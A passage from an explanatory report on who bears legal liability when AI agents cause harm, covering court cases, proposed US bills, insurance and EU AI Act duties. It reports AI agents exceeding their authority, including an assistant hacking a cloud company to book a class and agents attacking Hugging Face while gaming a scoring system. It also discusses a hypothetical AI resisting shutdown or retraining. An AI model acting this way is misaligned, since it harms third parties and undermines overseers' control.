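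*Mobley v. Workday* uses agency law differently, because the alleged agent is a company. Employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants, and Derek Mobley claims that it disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age and disability. He argues that Workday, though not his prospective employer, is liable as the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to proceed, reasoning that the employers had allegedly handed over to Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting applicants.

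In May 2025 the judge also gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday suggested the group could number hundreds of millions, and she replied that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in March 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that they now allege the software used signs of disability, such as gaps in employment and medical leave. People of Color in Tech (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the judge had not rejected this claim. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

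Autonomy complicates liability less in this case than in most, because Mobley alleges "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantaged a protected group, whether or not anybody intended it to. If the agency theory succeeds, a developer whose software makes decisions for its customers could be liable alongside those customers.

### Contract

When the parties have an agreement, suing for breach of contract is often simplest. The claimant shows what the other party promised, how it broke the promise and the loss that resulted. But a contract also depends on what people knew and intended, which is unclear if two programs made the deal.

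In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's courts had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials and lost access to outside prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades. The law sometimes allows this if one party made a mistake and the other knew about it, but no human at B2C2 had been watching. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not known of any mistake, and held the trades binding. The dissenting judge asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought of the price.

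Both programs followed fixed rules, so looking at the programmer's knowledge made some sense. An AI agent may make a choice that neither its programmer nor its user ever considered, and the company behind it could then say nobody knew anything. The dissenting judge's test seems better suited to agents because the court needs to look only at the deal itself. But as IMDA's group observed, businesses could not be sure a trade was final until a court had decided whether it was reasonable.

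Contracts can also move losses from the companies that supply an agent to the businesses that use it. In the earlier example, the wholesaler's agent paid £18,400 to the wrong supplier, partly because the platform did not require approval for payments under £20,000. Suppose the platform's standard terms limit its liability to the customer's fees for the past year, which were £3,000. The wholesaler then recovers at most £3,000, even if it proves that the platform was careless, and bears the other £15,400. If the model developer's terms limit its liability to the platform in the same way, most of the loss stays with the wholesaler, which knew least about the software.

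A large customer may be able to negotiate the terms. If its staff review purchases every Friday, for example, it could insist on a right to cancel any purchase by its agent within a week. Small firms and consumers usually have to accept the standard terms, but some laws limit what those terms can do. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a British statute that also applies in Singapore, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable. It is still unclear what is reasonable for AI agents. A warning that the agent "may take unexpected actions" covers almost everything that could go wrong and gives the customer very little help in preventing it.

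These terms generally do not bind third parties, because under the doctrine of privity only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it or be bound by it. Z never agreed that Alice should be responsible for everything her agent did, so that clause cannot by itself prevent Z from suing Y. The group noted that such a disclaimer might still affect whether Y owed a duty of care, though it should carry little weight against someone who never saw it. Privity also means that Z cannot enforce any promise about safety that Y made to Alice.

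A contract can still determine who pays in the end. Suppose the user had been a firm that had agreed to indemnify Y, meaning to repay Y for any claims arising from the firm's use of the agent. If Z won £200,000 from Y, Y could demand that sum from the firm. Z would still be paid as long as Y was solvent, but Y would have less reason to make the agent safer.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. It prohibits obtaining information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. A violation can be a crime, and victims with certain kinds of loss can also sue.

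Amazon sued Perplexity under the act in November 2025. Perplexity is an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click, and that the browser on the user's own computer then contacts Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban, in March 2026.

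On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The act applies to "whoever" gains access, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court was also reluctant to read a criminal statute in a way that could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

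An earlier decision by the same court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), had seemed to favour Amazon. It held that a website can withdraw another company's permission to enter, even if users have given that company their passwords (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). The judges treated Amazon's case as different because *Power Ventures* was mainly about authorisation and assumed that the company itself gained access.

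The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law for the assistant's actions (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). A trade association that supported Amazon complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The complaint has some merit, because Perplexity's servers decided where to click, yet the outcome depended on which computer sent the request. An agent that did the same shopping from the company's own servers might be treated differently.

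On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its rejection of Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

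If the user is the one who gains access, the user may also be the one who is liable, as the law professor Eric Goldman notes in his comments on McCarthy's article. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon is already doing so. When it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, its message to shoppers referred to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Contract claims under such terms can succeed even when hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cite the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not unauthorised access, but hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

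Comet's users wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, but Alice wanted a place in a class, and neither she nor anyone at Y intended the agent to break into Z's servers. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the agent cannot commit the offence either, because it is not a person. So when an agent breaks into a system unprompted, there may be no one who has committed a crime, even though a human who did the same thing would have. A company that kept running an agent after learning that it broke into other people's systems would have a weaker defence, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company intended the access rather than merely risked it.

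## What changes to liability law have been proposed?

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. Hacking laws require intent, which perhaps nobody had, and a person with no relationship to the developer who sues for negligence may fail to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Even a strong claim is of little use if the evidence is inside the developer's systems or the developer cannot pay. Each of the main proposals addresses some of these problems.

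| Proposal | Who would pay | What someone must prove | Weakness it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | That a developer lacked reasonable safeguards, or that an operator knowingly ran an agent that recklessly did damage | No human intended the break-in | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Providers of consumer agents, through penalties | A breach of the agent's duties to its user | Contracts that leave the user responsible for everything | In a Senate committee |
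| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developers, and sometimes deployers | A defect, carelessness or a broken warranty | Doubt about whether software is a product | A Senate bill from 2025 |
| Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Developers of the most powerful models | That the model caused the harm | Victims cannot see how the developer worked | A model bill |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Whatever the accompanying liability rule requires | The developer cannot pay | Under discussion |
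| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Whoever was at fault | Fault, and damage from what the AI did | The link between the two is hidden in the model | Withdrawn in 2025 |

### Hacking that nobody intended

On 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws could be of limited use against AI companies because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The next day, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

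According to MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator, roughly a deployer or user, liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators or developers from committing hacking offences.

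The operator test is puzzling if "recklessly" describes the agent, because recklessness normally means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. Hawley explains the test more clearly in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he says users would be liable if they deployed an agent recklessly. Under that version, Alice, whose assistant hacked a cloud company to book her a class, would probably not be liable, because she had told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive.

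The developer test's knowledge requirement would excuse few large developers, because a model that writes good software can probably also find weaknesses in other people's software, and the leading companies test for this. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in negligence. The test would still be a real improvement for victims, because they would not have to show that anybody meant to break in.

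The case for imprisoning the heads of AI companies, as Murphy proposes, is less convincing. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable safeguards for an agent, so a manager who guessed wrongly could become a criminal. At a panel in Washington on 13 October, participants warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent did something unlawful, although recklessness is enough under some statutes (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). The bill could meet this objection by reserving criminal penalties for developers who ignored a known danger. Under such a rule, a company that restarted its tests after two alerts, as OpenAI did in July, would be more exposed to prosecution than one whose agent found a flaw nobody had suspected.

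Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee worried instead that regulation would let China overtake the United States. But the bill would not stop anyone from developing AI, and without it the victim of a break-in may have to bear the cost. In July, the victim was another American technology company. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November.

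### A duty to the user

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act covers agents that shop, bank and make bookings for consumers. He published a draft in June and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to a summary of the draft quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must by law put another person's interests first.

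Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) sets out the duties an AI agent would owe its user. The agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must take the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records as it works, and get the user's consent before handing its authority to anyone else. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent meets these duties, and no contract can waive them. Company Y, which sold Alice her assistant, could not escape them by warning her that it "may take unexpected actions".

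Under one proposal, only agents on a register kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use large online platforms, and the platforms would have to admit them on the same terms as human users. The FTC could remove providers from the register if they repeatedly broke the rules. It would also count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that affected 10,000 users could be expensive for the provider.

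The main objection is that the bill does not determine who bears a loss. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill does not divide that loss among the user, hotel, platform and provider, or define when an agent can bind its user to a deal. Under the June draft, the FTC would only develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

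The duties also protect only the user. When Alice's agent hacked the cloud company, it arguably broke its duty to her, because she could not reasonably have expected it to do so. The cloud company and its customers, who suffered most of the harm, would not be protected by a duty owed to Alice.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Strict liability, unlike negligence, makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes no matter how careful the developer was. A hypothetical example shows how each rule affects a developer's decisions. The developer sells an agent that may, at most once a year, break into a stranger's computers and do $10 million of harm. An enforced approval step costs $200,000 a year, and constant monitoring costs another $200,000.

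| Precautions (invented figures, per year) | Their cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require both precautions | Under negligence, if courts require only the approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Approval step | $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
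| Approval step and monitoring | $400,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The expected harm is the chance of a break-in multiplied by $10 million, and the negligence columns assume that a careless developer pays for every break-in. Taking both precautions gives society the lowest total cost, $500,000 for precautions and expected harm combined. It is also cheapest for the developer under strict liability, and under negligence if courts require both precautions. So far, the choice of rule affects only who bears the remaining $100,000 of expected harm.

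Negligence and strict liability lead to different precautions if courts set the standard of care too low. Suppose other developers use only an approval step and judges accept that as reasonable. Under negligence, the developer saves $200,000 by leaving out monitoring, and the expected harm to strangers rises from $100,000 to $400,000. Under strict liability, the developer still saves money by monitoring, because it must pay for the harm even if a judge would consider its precautions reasonable. Courts could easily make this mistake while there is little settled practice for agents.

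The difficulty of proving carelessness has a similar effect. If courts require both precautions but victims can prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, a developer that takes no precautions expects to pay $250,000, which is less than the $400,000 it would spend on taking both. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, though victims must still show that the developer's agent caused the damage.

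The liability rule can also determine whether the developer sells the agent at all. Suppose sales bring in $450,000 a year after all other costs. A careful developer would make $50,000 under negligence but lose $50,000 under strict liability, so it would withdraw the agent under the stricter rule. Withdrawal is the right result if the sales figure captures all the agent's benefits. But if customers get another $200,000 of benefit beyond what they pay, withdrawal costs society $150,000. This is the best argument against strict liability, especially for a technology whose benefits spread well beyond its buyers. The argument is weaker if the developer can raise its prices to cover the harm.

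Law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Legislators would therefore have to impose it. Ohm proposed to the Senate subcommittee that strict liability apply to serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). For other losses, he suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute. Hugging Face would have needed to sue under that statute, because nobody was physically hurt.

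The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute compares these developers to companies in other ultra-hazardous activities and argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only the developer has access to the evidence. The bill would not have covered the July attack either, because the damage was limited. Restricting the rule to catastrophes makes it easier to accept, but victims of smaller harms would still have the same difficulty proving their case.

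The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would allow lawsuits on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous (Drug & Device Law, 2025). Even strict liability under the bill requires proof of a defect, which is hard to establish for a system with no single purpose. Drug & Device Law also objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

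Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but they could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Dismissal would help small firms that know little about the model they bought. The bill also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" (Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*). Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has already limited its liability by updating its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

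Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute, written for US states, would classify the most advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability along the supply chain. A victim could then collect the full sum from any one liable party, which would have to recover the others' shares itself. The victim in a five-party dispute like the wholesaler's would not need to work out each party's percentage of the fault. But a party that was 5 per cent at fault could end up paying for everything if the others had gone bankrupt.

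On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties have the most to gain from a new law because they have no contract with the developer to rely on.

### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. If the developer in the example has $1 million, it can lose no more than that from a $10 million break-in. Its expected cost from taking no precautions is then only $100,000, a tenth of the expected harm, so it has no financial reason to buy the approval step.

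Compulsory insurance could restore the developer's incentive to take precautions. An insurer that knew the risks would charge at least $1 million a year to cover the agent without the two precautions and about $100,000 with them. The developer would save far more on its premium than the precautions cost, and victims would have an insurer to pay them.

The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power in the United States. Operators must carry private insurance for each plant, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that. For the most serious accidents they also give up certain defences, so victims do not have to prove fault.

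Applied to AI, this would make each developer pay for its competitors' disasters as well as its own, giving the industry a reason to police itself. But with six large developers instead of more than 90 reactors, each would have to contribute about 15 times as much to raise the same sum. The cap is also a subsidy, since developers would not pay the full cost of the very worst outcomes.

Keith reports that the October panel raised two further difficulties. The technology changes too quickly for insurers to price the risk easily, and different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. Insurance depends on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims in a week. If an insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and the incentive in the example disappears.

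After a disaster that destroyed the economy, no court could enforce damages and no insurer could pay them. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophic, so that developers pay for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe happens. A jury would have to estimate how close a limited accident came to being a disaster, which would be very hard to do reliably.

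### The EU's withdrawn directive

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission proposed a more modest change in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, which kept liability based on fault but made it easier to prove that the fault caused the harm.

A claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that what the AI did, or failed to do, caused the damage. If the defendant's fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI, the court would have presumed that it did unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and would have presumed that a defendant who refused had broken its duty. For AI that was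 not high-risk, which would include many office and shopping agents, the presumption that the fault influenced the AI would have applied only if the court found that influence excessively difficult to prove.

In the class-booking case, this would have helped the cloud company, which would have had to show that Company Y had a duty to build in an enforced approval step and had not done so, but not that the missing step caused the agent to break in. Unlike the revised Product Liability Directive, the proposal also covered companies' claims and any financial loss that national law recognised.

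The best objection is that claimants generally had to prove fault before they got the presumption, and proving fault is often the hardest part of a claim. The exception was where a defendant refused to disclose evidence. Businesses also complained that the proposal overlapped with the revised Product Liability Directive.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the member states and Parliament, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, protested that this would leave companies and victims with legal uncertainty. Some critics suspected that the Commission had given in to pressure from the technology industry. The withdrawal leaves negligence claims to the national laws of the 27 member states.

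### Whose act was it?

Some scholars think courts need a better way to connect an agent's conduct to a person more than they need a new ground for suing. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, point out that the law already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds. They propose treating an AI agent's conduct similarly, without making the agent a legal person. They write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." An article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq lists five factors for deciding whether to treat conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The right-hand column applies them to Alice's assistant.

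| Factor | What a court would ask | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far did the agent go beyond what a human directed? | Very far: she asked for a booking and it hacked a company |
| Goal persistence | Did it keep pursuing its objective despite obstacles? | Yes, it broke in because the service was down |
| Inducement of reliance | Did its design encourage people to trust it or become attached to it? | Probably, since it handled her card details |
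| Opacity | Can anyone explain or reconstruct what it did? | Partly, from written reasoning that may be unreliable |
| Deployment context | Was the setting high-risk, or were the users vulnerable? | No, it was booking a class |

This could help where a claim requires intent, as under the hacking statute. A court could treat the break-in as intentional and then ask which company should be held responsible. But the factors do not settle that second question, and the first complicates it. An agent's conduct looks more intentional the further it departs from its instructions, even though humans intended that conduct less. This mismatch may be acceptable if the result is an order to pay compensation, but much less so if someone could go to prison. Opacity also seems to have little to do with intention. It is a better reason to make the company that designed the agent explain what happened.

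Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. They base the scheme on medieval English law, which treated dogs, dangerous animals with owners, foxes and wolves differently. Harvard Magazine describes the proposal in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

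| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as New York City's chatbot for businesses: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of people have modified: largely tolerated, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients: closer regulation, and the owner is liable | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create more agents: regulators keep them away from anything dangerous |

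The scheme's main strength is that it treats an agent's lack of an owner as a danger in itself. It suits cases like the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer, where nobody could identify the agent's operator. For agents that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests insurance pools funded by the industry or compensation funds run by governments. Victims would have to prove only that such an agent had harmed them, and careful developers would help pay for harm caused by careless developers' agents.

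General-purpose agents fit the scheme badly because their risk depends on the task. The same model may count as a Pomeranian when it drafts a menu and as a pit bull when it sorts emergency patients. The article also describes the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI owned the agents, ran them on its own systems and admitted this within days. They seem closer to escaped pit bulls. Agents should not count as ownerless just because their developer lost control of them.

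### Could the AI itself be liable?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. An electronic person would need its own money to pay compensation, so the idea came with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The new status would have let a victim claim against the robot without finding out which of its makers was at fault.

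More than 150 experts signed an open letter in 2018 against giving AI systems legal personality, and the European Commission did not adopt the idea. The European Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems should not have legal personality.

In a 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the people*, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the strongest objection to electronic personhood, which is that people could use it to shield themselves from liability. A company might put a risky activity in the name of an AI with little money, leaving victims to sue the AI. They compared this to the International Tin Council, a body set up by governments that ran out of money in 1985 and whose creditors failed to make the member states pay. Companies already offer their shareholders similar protection, but courts can sometimes hold the people who abused a company liable. Company directors can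 also go to prison, whereas an AI system has no directors unless the law requires some.

A law could reduce this danger by requiring each electronic person to hold enough money or insurance and by also keeping its developer liable. But the victim could then sue the developer or claim on the insurance, so it is hard to see what the AI's legal personality would add.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems whose own goals conflict with ours. Humans would want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and the system would want to prevent that. The two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by striking first, whatever the other did, even though both would prefer peace.

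Salib and Goldstein propose changing the incentives of autonomous AI systems by letting them own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs. A system that could trade would keep gaining from peace with humans, and would lose those gains if it attacked them. It would also own assets that a court could take, so liability for harm would deter it more than it would deter a chatbot, which owns nothing.

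This works only if the system cares about what it owns and expects humans to respect its rights. A system much more powerful than humans might also find it easier to take what it wanted than to trade for it. There is little reason to introduce these rights now, because present-day agents do not clearly have the lasting interests the argument requires. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to fool a scoring system, so fining them would have been pointless.

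The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes that the law impose real duties on AI agents, even if they have no rights. The statement "that AI violated the Sherman Act" (the main US antitrust law) could then be as true as the same statement about a person. The paper contrasts this with a "fictive" approach, under which an AI breaks the law if it does something that would have been illegal for a human.

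Either approach could help with vicarious liability, under which an employer is normally liable only if its employee committed a wrong. If software cannot commit a wrong, its deployer is not liable on that basis. Legislators could fill this gap by making a company liable for its agent's conduct as if an employee had done the same thing. The cloud company could then sue whoever counted as the agent's employer without proving that anybody had been careless. Legislators would still have to specify whether the employer was Alice, who gave the agent its task, or Company Y, which designed it and could have stopped it.

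## What duties do developers, deployers and users have before any harm occurs?

People can claim compensation only after they have suffered a loss, and by then the cloud company in the class-booking case might be unable to prove anything. Regulators can also require precautions in advance, such as testing a model, limiting an agent's access or appointing a competent person to supervise it. These duties are most useful when they fall on whoever can carry them out. For an AI agent, that is rarely one party, because the developer knows the model's weaknesses, the deployer sets the agent's permissions and the user chooses the task.

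### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its developer intends it for a listed use, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

| Party | Main duties | When authorities can enforce them |
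|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Since 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, and also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | As above |
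| Developer of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, write instructions, and assess the system before selling it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, check the input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend it if a risk appears | As above |

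Model developers have had their duties since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them to the dates in the table, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

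Under the Act, the Commission can already fine a model developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that runs a hiring agent does not yet have a duty under the Act to supervise it, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. Until December 2027, most of the Act's enforceable duties fall on model developers, who know the least about how people use their models.

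A model has "systemic risk" if it could do widespread harm because its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such abilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission will not accept the model's safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has risks that somebody must keep assessing (European Commission, 2025).

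The Commission also treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so the duty to assess systemic risk can cover tests before release. This is sensible because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

The information that developers must pass on is general. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a developer must document known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Each bank has to assess its own risks, often without knowing what the developer assumed.

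Most of a deployer's duties require care rather than a particular result. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend a system as an exception, because it is absolute once the deployer has reason to think there is a risk. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their field of use, with little regard to their autonomy. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so even in the EU, the wholesaler in the earlier example would have had no duty under these rules to appoint an overseer for an agent that could spend almost £20,000 without approval. Private users like Alice have no deployer's duties, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal purposes.

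### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. The deployer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. This division roughly matches what each party controls, since only the developer can build a working stop function and only the deployer can give the overseer time to use it.

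An agent makes these requirements harder to meet. Suppose a hiring agent reads 400 applications, looks up each applicant online and invites 12 to interview. The recruiter can easily remove a name from the list. To find out who should have been on it, she would have to read the other 388 applications, which would take more than 19 hours at three minutes each. She would also need to know what the agent found online and how much weight it gave to each item.

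Baum and colleagues argue that rules like Article 14 rely on ideas of oversight developed for systems in which a person can intervene at identifiable points, but they think Article 14 arguably allows anticipatory oversight as well. If regulators agree, the employer could comply by telling the agent which online information to ignore and checking a sample of the rejections. Green proposed that public bodies publish evidence that their overseers catch mistakes. Article 14 does not require this of employers, and the experiments on oversight suggest that many overseers would miss mistakes.

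### When a modifier becomes the developer

A company that modifies someone else's model may take on the developer's duties for that modification. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that building a model into a product without modifying it usually doesn't create these duties. The company may still have other duties as the product's developer.

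CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission assumes such a change if the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* adds that a modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The companies in this table are invented.

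| Modification | Original training (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Computation used by the modifier (FLOP) | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model for customer service | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²¹ | No: 0.01 per cent of the original |
| Retraining the same model extensively | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes: 40 per cent |
| Adapting a model with systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
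| Adapting a smaller model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 2 × 10²² | No |

The third company is over the threshold partly because it does not know how much compute the original training used. If it learned that the figure was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its share would be only 13 per cent. A developer that keeps this figure secret can therefore worsen its customers' legal position.

A more serious weakness is that computation measures how much work went into a change rather than what the change does. The firm in the earlier example that removed a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests might use as little computation as the customer-service firm in the first row, and so fall 99.97 per cent short of the threshold. The underlying test could still cover the firm, because it has arguably changed the systemic risk a great deal, but a firm that looks only at the threshold would conclude that it doesn't need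 to do anything.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a model normally has to document only their changes and the data they added. But someone who becomes the developer of a modified model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the European Commission.

### A law built on "intended purpose"

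Separate rules apply to anyone who changes a system rather than a model. A deployer takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The intended purpose is the use the developer describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

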